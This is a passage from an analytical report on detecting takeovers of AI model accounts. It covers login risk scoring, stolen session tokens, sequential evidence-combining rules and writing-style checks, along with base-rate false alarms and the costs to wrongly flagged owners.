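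Country alone barely separated owners from intruders, since it was already in the account's history for 96.3 percent of legitimate logins and 93.3 percent of takeovers. LinkedIn was already using a country check, and attackers who failed it were less likely to end up among the takeovers, so the second figure doesn't show that most attackers connect from the owner's country. At Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company, Wiefling and colleagues found that 97 percent of identified attacks came from outside the victim's country.

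Freeman and colleagues also simulated an attacker who used the same browser as the owner and an IP address in the owner's country. The model detected 74 percent of these logins. Without data on the reputation of IP addresses and browsers, it detected only 19 percent, compared with 10 percent for flagging logins at random. The owner's login history therefore contributed little. The simulated attacks also came disproportionately from addresses with a bad reputation, so 74 percent is probably too high for an intruder with an ordinary home connection in the same country.

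### How often owners have to prove who they are

Wiefling and colleagues applied the same formula, without the reputation term, to a year of logins by 3.3 million Telenor customers. They simulated three kinds of attacker who already had the password. The first connected from anywhere in the world. The second used an address in the owner's country and a popular browser. The third chose an address and a browser that the owner was likely to use.

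The table shows how many logins typically passed before an owner with 12 past logins had to provide more proof.

| Attackers blocked | From anywhere | From the owner's country | Also imitating the owner's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | Not asked | 12 | 12 |

Real takeovers were harder to detect. Telenor's security team had confirmed 87 of them. To detect 68 (78 percent), the system had to ask account owners for more proof of identity about once every six logins. To detect 72 (83 percent), it had to ask more than once every two logins.

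Most customers had fewer than 12 past logins, and the average was 3.8. With four past logins, blocking 99 percent of attackers from the owner's country meant asking for more proof at every second login. At the same level of protection, people who logged in daily had to provide more proof about every fourth time, and those who logged in weekly or less had to do so almost every time. Wiefling and colleagues attribute this to the longer gaps between logins, during which people update their browser or get a new IP address. The formula also gives people who seldom log in a higher score, because their p(u | L) is small.

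This is a problem for assistants, because someone who uses ChatGPT every day may stay logged in for weeks. A heavy user can therefore look like an occasional one to a system that counts only logins. The provider could instead build the history from the addresses and browsers of ordinary requests, which would give it far more data on each user.

### Copied session tokens

Risk-based authentication calculates a risk score at login, but an intruder with a copied session token doesn't need to log in. The provider never scores the intruder unless it also checks later requests.

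Paganini (2026) quotes Anthropic telling the affected Claude users that phones and tablets did not appear to be involved in the thefts (*Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions*). A provider might therefore have reason to check browser sessions more strictly than phone app sessions.

Okta found many tokens for other assistants in the sample of infostealer data that contained the 561 Anthropic tokens. Some were JSON web tokens, which carry the user's permissions, so a server can accept one without looking up the session in a central database. Most of these expired within an hour, but browsers renew them with longer-lived tokens, which malware can also steal.

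A separate search turned up 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them set by OpenAI. A thief can use an encrypted token without being able to read it, by sending it back to the server unchanged. When criminals released the data, 1,843 web tokens, encrypted and unencrypted, had not expired. Okta does not break that total down by provider or report trying any of the tokens, so the total does not show how many ChatGPT sessions were usable.

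The same data contained 9,213 unexpired Google tokens. Many people log in to their assistant through Google, so a thief with a working Google session might open the assistant without stealing the assistant's own token. That would at least create a new login, which the provider could score for risk.

### Company accounts in stolen data

According to Ankura (2026), the security company SOCRadar analyzed over a million infostealer records related to AI services and covering more than 80,000 corporate domains. It then examined 482 large companies in detail and found 5,434 records linked to about 1,500 work email addresses. Of those companies, 295 had appeared in stolen data within the previous 90 days.

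OpenAI accounts or sessions turned up at 358 of the 482 companies and made up about 90 percent of the records. Infobae's *Cómo evitar que los hackers roben tu cuenta de IA* (2026) gives the 358 companies as about 90 percent of the total, but 358 out of 482 is 74 percent. SOCRadar attributes OpenAI's large share to how widely employees use ChatGPT, often without their employer's knowledge. The share is not evidence that ChatGPT is less secure than its competitors.

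Antipov (2026) adds in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой* that the 80,000 domains are not 80,000 confirmed break-ins, and that the 482 companies aren't representative of companies in general. Claude barely appears in SOCRadar's records, but Okta found Anthropic tokens on 404 of 5,871 infected machines. SOCRadar's detailed sample covers work addresses at large companies, so it would miss people who use Claude through a personal account.

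Infobae claims that changing the password does not disconnect an intruder, while Antipov writes that it does not always end an open session. Antipov's version is more plausible, because the outcome depends on whether the provider cancels existing sessions when the password changes. If a server accepts web tokens without checking a central database, it may keep accepting one until it expires, even after the owner has changed the password.

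### Travelers, VPNs and shared computers

An intruder with a stolen token can also avoid appearing to use a new device. Okta describes "anti-detect" browsers, which load the stolen session data and help the intruder evade security controls. Many also let the intruder connect through a proxy, a computer elsewhere that passes on the traffic, so the requests seem to come from the proxy's location. A reseller in another country can therefore appear to be in the owner's city.

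Wiefling and colleagues found that measuring the round-trip time of a signal between the server and the user is a promising way to make location harder to fake. An intruder far from the owner can use a VPN to show a local address but can't shorten the distance the signal travels. To get a realistic delay, the intruder would need access to a device in the owner's area. Some criminals have such access, since a botnet may include a computer in the right city.

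Owners produce the same signs innocently. An owner who opens a laptop in a Lisbon hotel connects from a new IP address, internet provider and country. A VPN can cause the same changes every day. If an owner in Seattle sends a message from a phone, then another 20 minutes later from a laptop whose VPN connects through Amsterdam, a check for "impossible travel", which looks for two locations too far apart for the time between them, would register this as a trip of nearly 8,000 kilometers in 20 minutes.

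A VPN can lower or raise the score, depending on how the owner uses it. If the owner always connects through the same VPN server, its address becomes familiar and the score falls. But thousands of other customers may share that address, including an intruder who subscribes to the same service. If the VPN switches between countries, almost every login looks unfamiliar, and the poor reputation of some shared addresses raises the score further.

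A family member on the owner's computer has the opposite effect, because the login at home in the example above would score 0.000002 no matter who was at the keyboard. If the owner has stayed logged in, there is no login to score. Timing offers little help. Freeman and colleagues roughly compared the time between logins and found very similar patterns for owners and attackers. A partner who uses the laptop only after the owner goes to bed might stand out by hour of day, but so would an owner who couldn't sleep.

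### Checking the connection after login

A provider can keep comparing addresses and devices throughout a session. Okta sells a service that does this for company logins. When the address or device changes, the service reapplies the company's security rules, and an administrator can end the employee's sessions across many applications at once.

A phone gets a new IP address whenever it switches from home Wi-Fi to the mobile network, so ending the session at every change of address would make the assistant unusable. A change of browser is more suspicious, because the session token normally stays in the browser that received it. An update may change the browser's version number, but it wouldn't explain a switch from Chrome on Windows to Firefox on Linux. Two browsers using the same token at the same time would be more suspicious still. An intruder could hide the change of browser with a good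 anti-detect browser, but would have to wait until the owner was offline to avoid simultaneous use.

SOCRadar recommends watching for reused tokens and keeping sessions short. Short sessions give a thief less time and give the provider more logins to score, but the owner also has to log in more often. Companies can also accept connections only from their own network addresses. This blocks a stolen token used from anywhere else, but it would lock out an ordinary owner who left home.

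Owners can sometimes spot an intruder themselves. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* advises affected Claude users to revoke any sessions they don't recognize. This works best against someone who logged in with a stolen password, because that login creates a separate session. An intruder who uses a copied token shares the owner's session, so a list of sessions may show both as one familiar entry. Revoking that session logs both out, but ThaiCERT warns that malware still on the computer can steal the next one.

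### Tying a session to one device

A more direct solution is to make a copied token useless. Device-Bound Session Credentials, which some browsers support, ties the session to a secret key on the owner's device. The session continues only if the browser can prove it still has the key. A thief who copies the token to another computer doesn't have the key, so they can't keep the session going.

This would also improve detection. A new address has many innocent explanations, but if a session token arrives from a device without the right key, someone has almost certainly copied it. The main exception would be an owner who moved their browser data to a new computer.

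According to Okta, Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can support the technology, but websites also have to add it to their servers. An owner with a browser that supports it therefore gets no protection from it until the assistant's provider adds it too. Okta says the technology is still in its early days and expects wider adoption to make a measurable difference.

In 2024, Google tried to stop token theft with App-Bound Encryption, which encrypts sensitive data stored by the browser, but infostealer developers quickly found ways around it. Tying the session to a device is a stronger defense because the stolen data is of little use on another device, even if the thief can read it. But it does not stop malware that sends requests through the owner's browser, since those requests come from the device that holds the key.

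## Combining the signals into an alarm

Few of these signals are strong enough to act on alone. A new IP address or home city can indicate a thief, but the owner may be staying at a hotel or have moved house. A provider can use the same arithmetic to combine different signals or to add up one weak signal over many messages.

### Adding up the evidence

The odds that an intruder is speaking are the probability that it is an intruder divided by the probability that it is the owner. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after an observation:

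new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If several observations are independent, the provider multiplies their likelihood ratios. It can also add the logarithms, which makes it easy to keep a running total:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + …

An observation that points to an intruder adds to the total, and one that points to the owner subtracts from it. Logarithms in this section are natural.

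The calculation starts with the odds that an intruder controls an account, before the provider looks at any signal. These odds come from the base rate, the share of accounts that intruders control. There seems to be no published rate for assistant accounts. The nearest figure is from Bursztein and colleagues, who counted nine hijackings a day per million active Google accounts in 2012 and 2013. That puts the starting odds at about 1 to 111,000, but it only gives a sense of scale because the figure is old and leaves out automated attacks and intruders who know the owner.

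The next table follows one account from there. The style ratio is based on PromptPrint's results, as explained below, and the other three ratios are invented.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm | Probability of an intruder afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.0009% |
| New device in a new city | 100 | 4.6 | 0.09% |
| Contradicts the stored home city | 20 | 3.0 | 1.8% |
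| Ten prompts in an unfamiliar style | 9.5 | 2.3 | 15% |
| Searches old chats for passwords | 10 | 2.3 | 63% |

After the first two observations, the speaker is still almost certainly the owner. It takes all four to make an intruder more likely than not.

### Signals with a common cause

The table treats the four observations as independent, but an owner who moves to Denver and buys a laptop there will cause the first two together. Once the provider has seen the new city in the network address, a new home city in the conversation is much less surprising. If this lowers the home city's ratio from 20 to 2, the final probability falls from 63 to 15 percent.

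Style and requests are also correlated, because a new topic changes both. An owner who starts a course in tax law will use unfamiliar words and ask unfamiliar questions. Suppose that 10 percent of owner sessions and 50 percent of intruder sessions have an unusual style, and that the same percentages contain unusual requests. Each signal then has a ratio of 5, and multiplying the two ratios gives 25. But if both signals appear together in 8 percent of owner sessions and 40 percent of intruder sessions, the correct ratio is 40/8, or 5, so the second signal adds no evidence.

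The general rule is to ask how surprising the second observation is once the first is known:

LR(x₁ and x₂) = LR(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁, intruder) / P(x₂ | x₁, owner)

A provider has plenty of data to estimate the denominator of that fraction, since it can count how often owners show both signals. The numerator is harder to estimate because it requires many confirmed takeovers. Without enough of them, the cautious choice is to count only the stronger of two signals that often occur together.

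Combining signals with the wrong weights can give worse results than using the best signal alone. In PromptPrint, the separation between genuine and impostor scores was 0.671 standard deviations for words and 0.159 for meaning. PromptPrint gave 70 percent of the weight to meaning, the weaker signal, and the separation of the combined scores fell to 0.471. If the two signals were independent and had the best possible weights, the separation would be √(0.671² + 0.159²), or about 0.69, which is only slightly better than words alone.

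The closest precedent for combining such different signals is *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing* (2015), which combined writing style, app use, web browsing and GPS location from 200 people using their own Android phones for at least 30 days. It measured how errors fall as the system takes longer to decide.

### How many prompts writing style would need

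PromptPrint's separation of 0.671 allows a rough estimate of how long a style check would take, if we assume that owners' and intruders' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread and that prompts are independent.

A single prompt says very little. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of owner prompts, the check would catch about 5 percent of intruder prompts. When the provider adds up the scores of n prompts, the difference between owner and intruder grows in proportion to n, but the random variation grows only with √n. The separation is therefore 0.671√n, and the number of prompts needed is

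n = ((z₁ + z₂) / 0.671)²

Here z₁ depends on the false alarm rate and z₂ on the detection rate. A false alarm rate of 1 percent gives z₁ = 2.33, and a detection rate of 90 percent gives z₂ = 1.28, so the check needs about 29 prompts. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer, or 1 in 100,000 batches, raises z₁ to 4.26 and the number of prompts to about 68, a little over twice as many.

### Detecting a takeover partway through

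These figures assume that one person wrote the whole batch, but a takeover can happen at any message. If the owner wrote the first 20 prompts of a batch of 29 and an intruder wrote the last nine, the owner's prompts would hide much of the change.

The statistician E. S. Page published a solution in 1954, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM rule, which was first used for quality control in factories. The provider keeps a running score S for each account and updates it with every message:

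Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

Here ℓₜ is the log likelihood ratio of message t. The provider raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The next table shows an invented example with h = 3.

| Message | Who is typing | Log likelihood ratio | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Owner | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Owner | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | Intruder | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | Intruder | −0.1 | 0.7 |
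| 6 | Intruder | +1.1 | 1.8 |
| 7 | Intruder | +0.9 | 2.7 |
| 8 | Intruder | +0.7 | 3.4 (alarm) |

The rule works because the log likelihood ratio is negative on average before the change and positive after it, as *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains. With PromptPrint's separation and the same assumptions as before, the average is −0.225 for the owner's prompts and +0.225 for an intruder's (0.671²/2 = 0.225). Ten intruder prompts therefore add about 2.25, which gives the likelihood ratio of 9.5 (e^2.25) in the first table.

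The score never drops below zero, so a long history of normal messages can't delay the detection of an intruder. Without that limit, 1,000 owner prompts would lower the score to about −225, and it would take about 1,000 intruder prompts just to bring it back to zero.

Even an account that is never stolen will eventually cause a false alarm, so the usual measure is the average time until one occurs. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, show that with threshold h, this average is at least eʰ observations. For one false alarm per 100,000 prompts, h can be ln(100,000), or about 11.5. An intruder's prompts raise the score by about 0.225 each, so the alarm goes off after about 11.5/0.225, or 51, of them. Because the guarantee understates the wait for a false alarm, a more exact approximation allows a lower threshold, which reduces the delay to about 40 prompts.

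Judging each prompt separately would be far slower. If a rule like this flagged 1 in 100,000 owner prompts, it would catch only about 1 in 6,000 intruder prompts.

Other signals can go into the same running score. A suspicious login with a ratio of 100 adds 4.6 at once, the same as 20 average intruder prompts, and reduces the expected delay from 51 prompts to about 31. A contradicted home city with a ratio of 20 adds the same as about 13 prompts.

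### Tests on phones

In *Quickest Intruder Detection for Multiple User Active Authentication*, Perera, Fierrez and Patel (2020) applied this kind of rule to faces seen by a phone's front camera. They joined video of the phone's legitimate user to video of an intruder and measured how many images the program needed after the switch to detect the intruder. On the harder of two datasets, with false alarms in 2 percent of tests, adding up the evidence across images took 5.6 images on average, while judging each image separately took 73. At one image every three seconds, that is about 17 seconds instead of more than three and a half minutes.

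The program also handled phones with several users. It compared each image with all of them and used the lowest log likelihood ratio, so the score rose only if the face looked unlike every legitimate user's. With seven users, the average delay was 7.8 images. A provider could treat a shared family account the same way, but then it would never flag a family member who reads someone else's chats.

Perera and colleagues also tested a version that skips some images after strong matches with a legitimate user. On the easier dataset, it used about 30 percent of the images. A provider could similarly cut computing costs by checking fewer messages on accounts that have recently looked normal.

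The study supports adding up evidence, but its delays don't apply to text because a face identifies someone much better than a ten-word prompt does.

*MultiLock* (2019) combined several biometric and behavioral signals on phones and reached an equal error rate of 2.9 percent, but it needed an average of five intruder sessions. That would be too slow to catch a thief who comes once for the chat history, but it might be fast enough to catch a reseller's customers or a colleague who borrows the account every week.

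The delay also depends on who the intruder is. *Data Driven Authentication* (2014), which built its profiles from phone sensors, detected more than 95 percent of simulated attacks, except when the attacker used the phone in the owner's usual places and tried to avoid detection. A partner using the owner's laptop is already in the owner's usual places.

### Why real delays would differ

The 51-prompt delay is an estimate from one summary figure, and the separation used to calculate it may be wrong for a takeover. PromptPrint's strict scoring of impostors probably makes strangers look harder to detect than they are, though this may not be true of a partner or colleague. The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the separation, so doubling the separation would reduce the delay to about 13 prompts, and halving it would increase the delay to about 205.

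PromptPrint's scores also don't follow the normal distributions that the estimate assumes. If they did, the word-based program would accept 5 percent of genuine prompts when 1 percent of impostor prompts pass, but it accepted 16.6 percent. It would also score a genuine prompt above an impostor prompt 68 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 62 percent. The first result is better than the estimate assumes and the second is worse, so the true delay could be shorter or longer than estimated.

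The assumption that prompts are independent is probably the most misleading. When an owner changes topic, the next 20 prompts may all look unfamiliar for the same reason. If every pair of prompts had a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number would carry no more information than 10 independent ones. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the check could then catch at most about 42 percent of intruders.

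PromptPrint used only the first message of each conversation, which avoided part of this problem. Its result therefore applies most directly to 51 conversations, not 51 messages in a row. In Zaman and Hoque's sample, 51 conversations is about two-thirds of the median user's history.

The provider also has to know what an intruder's messages look like, but Halme and Koivunen note that the distribution after a change is usually not known exactly. Perera and colleagues used other people's faces as a stand-in. A provider could use other customers' prompts, which would represent a random stranger reasonably well, but not the account holder's partner or a thief looking for passwords.

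Finally, the intruder may leave before the score reaches the threshold. An intruder as quick as the hijackers Google studied might send only a few prompts.

The provider may be able to decide sooner when a reseller is involved, because many accounts change hands at once. If ten accounts change hands on the same day and the provider adds their scores together, the total rises ten times as fast and reaches 11.5 after about five prompts per account. But the provider doesn't know in advance which ten accounts belong together. If it searches through many possible groups, some will look suspicious by chance, so it needs a higher threshold.

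### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when intruders are rare. People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99 percent accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because the 1 percent of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

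Suppose a provider checks a million accounts once a day with PromptPrint's best equal error rate of 38.1 percent, and intruders are using nine of them. The check catches 61.9 percent of the intruders, or five or six. It also flags 38.1 percent of the owners, or about 381,000 people. Only about one alarm in 68,000 points to an intruder, and the average owner gets flagged every two or three days.

Catching more intruders would barely make the alarms more reliable. If a check caught all nine but still flagged 381,000 owners, only about 1 in 42,000 of its alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right, the check would have to flag only as many owners as intruders. If it still caught five or six intruders, it could flag only 1 owner in 180,000 per day, so the average owner would see a false alarm about once in 490 years.

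The result depends on the hijacking rate, but the check would be impractical even if takeovers were ten times as common. It would then catch about 56 intruders and still flag 381,000 owners. The Google figure counts only new hijackings, whereas an intruder who stays for a week would be present for seven daily checks. Half of the hijacked Google accounts that owners recovered were back in their hands in less than 13 hours, but an intruder who changes nothing on an assistant account might go unnoticed for much longer.

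Axelsson reached a similar conclusion for a small computer network with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. Even a system that detected every intrusion would have to flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless events for 66 percent of its alarms to be right. If it detected only 70 percent of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58 percent of its alarms would still be right, so the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate.

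He considers an alarm that is right half the time barely usable, citing research on power stations and factories which suggests that most operators would already distrust it. That standard applies to alarms that people investigate. If the provider's response is automatic and causes the owner little trouble, the provider can accept a lower share of correct alarms.

Axelsson also concedes that his model may not fit someone using a stolen identity, because such a person could leave many more traces than a single event. A running score can combine those traces across prompts. If each of a million owners sends ten prompts a day, a CUSUM rule with one false alarm per 100,000 prompts would wrongly flag about 100 owners a day, compared with 381,000 for the daily check. Reducing the false alarms to nine a day, to match the number of new intruders, would raise the expected delay only from 51 prompts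 to about 62. An intruder who also sent ten prompts a day would still have the account for about six days before the alarm. Real prompts are not independent, so there would be more false alarms than calculated here.

Another version of the rule, by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, includes the base rate directly. It tracks the probability p that a takeover has already happened. Before each new message, it allows for a small chance ρ that the account has just changed hands:

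p + (1 − p)ρ

It then updates the result with the message's likelihood ratio. If the provider raises an alarm only once p reaches 50 percent, Halme and Koivunen's analysis implies that at most half of the alarms will be false, provided that ρ and the likelihood ratios are right.

### Starting from better odds

A provider can also reserve the style check for accounts it already suspects. In Freeman and colleagues' LinkedIn study, a login check that flagged 10 percent of legitimate logins caught 77 percent of takeovers, a likelihood ratio of 7.7, so a flagged login would raise the odds of an intruder from 1 in 111,000 to about 1 in 14,400. If every account logged in once that day and the provider checked style only after a flagged login, the daily check would flag about 38,000 owners instead of 381,000, and catch four intruders instead of five or six. This is a large improvement, but it still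 produces nearly 9,000 false alarms for every intruder caught. It also misses intruders who use copied session tokens.

Information from outside the account can raise the odds further. Bursztein and colleagues found that the contacts of hijacking victims were hijacked 36 times as often as random users over the following 60 days, because hijackers sent them phishing emails. That would raise odds of nine in a million to about 324 in a million.

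Finding the account's unexpired session token in stolen data would be much stronger evidence. If intruders controlled one in ten such accounts (an invented figure), about ten prompts of average strength would bring the odds to even, compared with 52 from the original base rate. But the provider could then simply cancel the token without waiting for any prompts.

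## Owners who would be flagged by mistake

A check that compares an account's current use with its past use raises false alarms when the owner's behavior changes. The change may last one evening or be permanent, and it may come from a new job, a new keyboard or a death in the family. How often these false alarms occur depends partly on how steady people's habits are when they use an assistant, which researchers have only recently begun to measure.

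### How steady the average owner is

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analyzes the opening prompts of 139,535 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. It uses a version of the data that separates the task, any supporting material such as a pasted article, and the wording around them. In "please write a Python program", the task is "write a Python program" and the wording is "please".

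Among the 2,032 most regular users, the average person had tried only two to four kinds of phrasing after about five conversations and rarely added more. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29 percent of later ones, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else. New kinds of task, however, kept appearing at a steady rate of about two in every three conversations.

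This helps a style check, but only if the check ignores anything the owner pasted and also the task itself, which PromptPrint's programs do not ignore. Without the task, there may be very little left to compare. One user whose history Zhu and colleagues print had stopped adding any wording beyond the task by the fourth conversation.

Phrasing also varied with the kind of task, most of all when people wanted emotional support. For each user, the study measured how far the average phrasing for one kind of task was from the average for everything else. For emotional support, this distance was nearly twice that for randomly chosen conversations and over 25 percent larger than that for coding, which came second.

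An owner who tries a new model may look like someone else to a takeover check. One study followed 246 people who started using GPT-4 after getting used to GPT-3.5. Their last few GPT-3.5 prompts were very similar to each other, but the cosine distance between those prompts and their first GPT-4 prompts was typically between 0.1 and 0.2. The average distance between two different users was about 0.156. Part of the shift could have come from people saving different tasks for the better model, or from another person using the same internet address.

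A provider knows when it releases a model and could relax the check for a while, although this would also help any intruder who arrived during that time. It would need to take special care with a check that looks for many accounts changing at once, because a popular release could look like a mass takeover.

### What the averages hide

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. They measured broader habits than phrasing, such as sentence length and the purpose and general subject of each conversation. Individual users changed little. Their sentences became 6 to 10 percent longer, and the number of different purposes and subjects fell by about 10 to 30 percent.

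Copilot users as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because people who joined later had different habits from the start. A provider that used its overall traffic to estimate how much owners change would therefore set its threshold too loosely.

If Copilot users are typical, a profile should become more reliable as an owner settles into a few uses, and false alarms should be most common among new owners. The WildChat data does not confirm this, because less active users tried more kinds of task over time and the most active showed no significant change. But WildChat identifies people only by internet address, which makes its individual histories less trustworthy.

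Neither dataset shows how many owners change a lot. Hicke and Tomlinson point out that users may change in different directions without affecting the average. If half of the users' messages became 30 percent longer and the other half's became 30 percent shorter, a check based on message length could flag them all. The categories are also broad. An owner who switches from tax law to gardening may still be looking up facts, so the purpose stays the same even though much of the vocabulary changes.

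The same study found that WildChat users most resembled the most active Copilot users. PromptPrint and much of PromptAnonBench rely on WildChat, so the error rates from these published tests of writing style may not apply to someone who opens an assistant twice a week.

### Owners with more than one style

Some owners vary far more than average, and a provider would probably flag them more often. Most of the evidence for this comes from how the checks work, rather than from counts of false alarms in each group.

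**People who write in two languages** effectively have two styles. COMPA would score a German message as fairly unusual even for someone who writes in German almost half the time. PromptPrint selected English-speaking users, so its error rates do not cover people who switch languages. Hicke and Tomlinson removed WildChat addresses that had conversations in more than three languages, because that much variety suggests a shared connection. This is sensible for cleaning data, but a provider that applied the same logic to accounts would mistake a multilingual owner for several people.

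A separate profile for each language would help if the owner had written enough in both. Someone with 75 conversations who uses Spanish for one in ten has only seven or eight in Spanish, which is probably too few for a reliable profile.

**People who dictate or use assistive software** may change several features of their writing at once. An owner who types "fix this para pls" at a desk might say "could you fix this paragraph for me" in the car, and the software would add capitals and punctuation that the owner never types. Spelling correction and word prediction could have similar effects. If an injury forces someone to start dictating, the change is sudden and lasting. The closest measurement of these effects is PromptPrint's paraphrasing test, but a paraphrasing program changes far more than a spelling corrector does.

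**People who paste machine-written text** send messages in a style that isn't theirs. A provider could exclude pasted passages, as Zhu and colleagues did, but it would have nothing left to compare if the owner had asked another assistant to write the request too.

### People who share an account

Some owners give their login to a friend or relative. Tom's Guide's *Think twice before sharing your AI subscription* warns against this because, unlike a streaming service, an assistant stores what people type and can remember their preferences. Survey figures on shared assistant accounts are hard to find, so it is unclear how common this is.

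A detector that was better at recognizing a change of speaker would raise more false alarms on shared accounts. If a roommate borrows the account with the owner's permission, the speaker really has changed, and the alarm is false only because the owner agreed. The roommate's messages may not show that permission.

The provider could keep a profile for each regular user, as Perera and colleagues did with faces on shared phones, but someone who borrows the account once would have no profile. Sharing also mixes facts about different people in the stored memory. If one person is vegan and another asks for steak recipes, each will keep contradicting what the assistant remembers.

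### Illness, grief and crisis

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, and one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. This suggests that many people turn to an assistant when something is wrong, though most of them are probably not in crisis.

Suppose an owner from Seattle spends two months in Denver caring for a dying parent. The owner uses the parent's computer, tells the assistant "I live in Denver now", and writes long messages without punctuation at three in the morning. The new device, different home city and unfamiliar style would look like three separate signs of an intruder, but all three result from the parent's illness.

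How often this would happen has to be inferred. Zhu and colleagues' finding about emotional support is relevant, but their category also includes ordinary personal advice and companionship, and they studied only the first message of each conversation. They found that people phrase such requests differently, but their results don't show how grief or illness changes a person's writing. The provider also can't safely assume that distress explains the change, since an intruder might write about a crisis too.

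### Adults mistaken for teenagers

ChatGPT's age prediction, which OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026, may be the closest existing system to a takeover check. It estimates from people's behavior whether they are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use and the age the user has given. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics people talk about.

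If OpenAI's system classifies a user as possibly under 18, it moves the account to a version for teenagers, which limits sexual, violent and other sensitive content. This can happen even to someone who has already used the adult version or who gave an adult's date of birth when signing up. When the classification is uncertain or information is missing, OpenAI applies the teen protections as the safer default. As a result, many of the mistaken restrictions fall on adults with unusual habits or new accounts.

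The account stays active, and OpenAI emails the user. An adult can correct the mistake by giving a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company that verifies ages. Persona's requirements vary by country, and in Italy it may ask for both.

Some adults objected to this. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes a Reddit user who threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Biometric Update, a trade publication, criticized OpenAI for calling the process fast and simple without plainly describing it as a biometric check. These complaints are evidence of what annoys people, but we can't use them to estimate how many adults the system misclassifies.

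OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is not perfect but gives no error rate on either page. The Decoder and Sherwood News cite a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. The equivalent error in a takeover check would be missing an intruder. Flagging an owner by mistake would be equivalent to classifying an adult as a minor, and the rate of that error could be higher or lower than 12 percent.

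Detecting a takeover would be harder than predicting age in two respects. First, intruders are probably far rarer than underage users, whose number The Decoder puts at about 100 million a week, or roughly one in eight if ChatGPT has the 800 million weekly users that Hurley cites. Second, adults have to prove their age only once, after which OpenAI stops running the prediction on their account. A thief could take over an account the day after its owner passes an identity check, so a takeover check has to keep running and may flag the same owner repeatedly.

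### What ban and appeal figures show

Providers also make mistakes when they ban accounts for breaking their rules. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3 percent to nearly 11 percent.

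These bans are for misuse rather than account takeovers. Anthropic says it may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy, for other breaches of its terms, or for being created from an unsupported location. Some owners may have been banned because an intruder broke the rules, but the published totals don't count those cases separately.

The totals don't give a false alarm rate for bans either. The 42,000 reversals are about 0.4 percent of all bans in that period, but fewer than 4 percent of bans led to an appeal. Someone who opened thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and a wrongly banned owner may switch to another assistant instead. The European Commission reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions by online platforms in the EU, and that the platforms reversed 30 percent of them. That figure mostly describes other kinds of service, and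 it also leaves out decisions that nobody appealed.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives counts of government requests and child-safety reports, but no overall count of bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes separate data files on moderation in the EU, but their suspension counts include warnings, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

### What a false alarm costs the owner

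The harm to a wrongly flagged owner depends on how the provider responds. If it requires an extra login, this may take half a minute for an owner whose phone is within reach, but an owner whose phone is in a hospital locker can lose access until evening.

A provider might instead keep the conversation going but withhold the stored memory. An owner halfway through a grant application would have to explain the project again. The more serious danger is that the owner doesn't notice. If the memory records that the owner takes blood thinners and the provider withholds it without saying so, a question about painkillers could get an answer that is safe for most people but not the owner.

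Locking an account can interrupt its owner's work. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a subscriber says that OpenAI closed their account in July 2026 without a clear explanation and rejected their appeal. They describe losing more than 30 customized versions of ChatGPT and 15 agents that they used every day for their business. These claims are unverified, and nothing suggests that OpenAI suspected a takeover, but a lock triggered by a false alarm would affect the owner in the same way.

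Anthropic lets some banned users log in to export their data or delete their account. A provider could not safely offer this to a suspected intruder, who could use the export to steal the owner's data. Users also have to log in to reach the appeal form, so an owner who couldn't log in would need another way to appeal, and the intruder might try to use that too.

Wrongly accusing an owner of being someone else could do the most harm when the owner is in crisis. Someone who has just written about wanting to die might be told that they don't sound like themselves and must prove who they are. Even if the check took only 30 seconds, they could close the window and not come back. TechRadar reports that, for many adults in teen mode, the extra click mattered less than the assistant misjudging them and asking for more personal information. None of this measures the effect on people in distress, but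 it suggests that the time a check takes is a poor measure of the harm it does.

### The case for checking anyway

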